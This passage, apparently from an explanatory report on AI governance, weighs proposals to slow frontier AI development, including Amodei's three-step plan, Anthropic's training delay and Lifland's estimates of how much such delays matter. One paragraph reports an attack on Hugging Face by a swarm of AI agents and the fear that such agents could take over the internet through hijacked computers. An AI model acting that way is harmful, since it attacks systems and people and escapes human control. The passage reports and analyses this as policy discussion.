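The time available to negotiate would depend on how fast the leader pulled ahead. Suppose China would negotiate seriously once it was 12 months behind, and Washington would stop needing a deal once it was 24 months ahead, both measured in months of Chinese progress. If American research ran 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the lead would grow by 0.9 months each month, leaving about 13 months for talks. If AI took over American research and made it ten times as fast as China's, the lead would grow by nine months each month, leaving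 about six weeks. Aschenbrenner expects the decisive lead to come from that kind of acceleration, so the hardest negotiation in his plan would have to happen when there was the least time for it.

A leader could avoid this by slowing down, but it would have to do so when it was closest to winning and just after its scientists had given it a much faster way to win.

### Amodei's "extra year or two"

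In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing down without a national project. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

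He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

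His numbers are hard to reconcile with a slowdown by democracies alone, because a delay of one or two years would use up a lead of six to twelve months if China did not slow down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would protect the lead with limits on chip exports and measures against theft and distillation. These might slow China enough, but Beijing objected to them when state media called his essay a Cold War playbook.

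Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but Trump rejected a slowdown. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when Amodei's own company was winning the race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps. He also welcomed the incident channel with China. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

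Anthropic had also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

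Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, and that the company released new models in September and November. But it also points out that Anthropic told investors about the delay in an October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but all the delays are much shorter than a year or two.

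Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Congress has passed neither proposal, and Washington and Beijing have not agreed to slow down.

Lifland wants the United States to use the time its existing lead provides to negotiate an international slowdown, instead of first trying to build a larger lead. AI companies would pause research and development as soon as possible, before the talks, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A seven-month lead would allow seven months of talks if China kept working at full speed, or 14 if it slowed to half speed.
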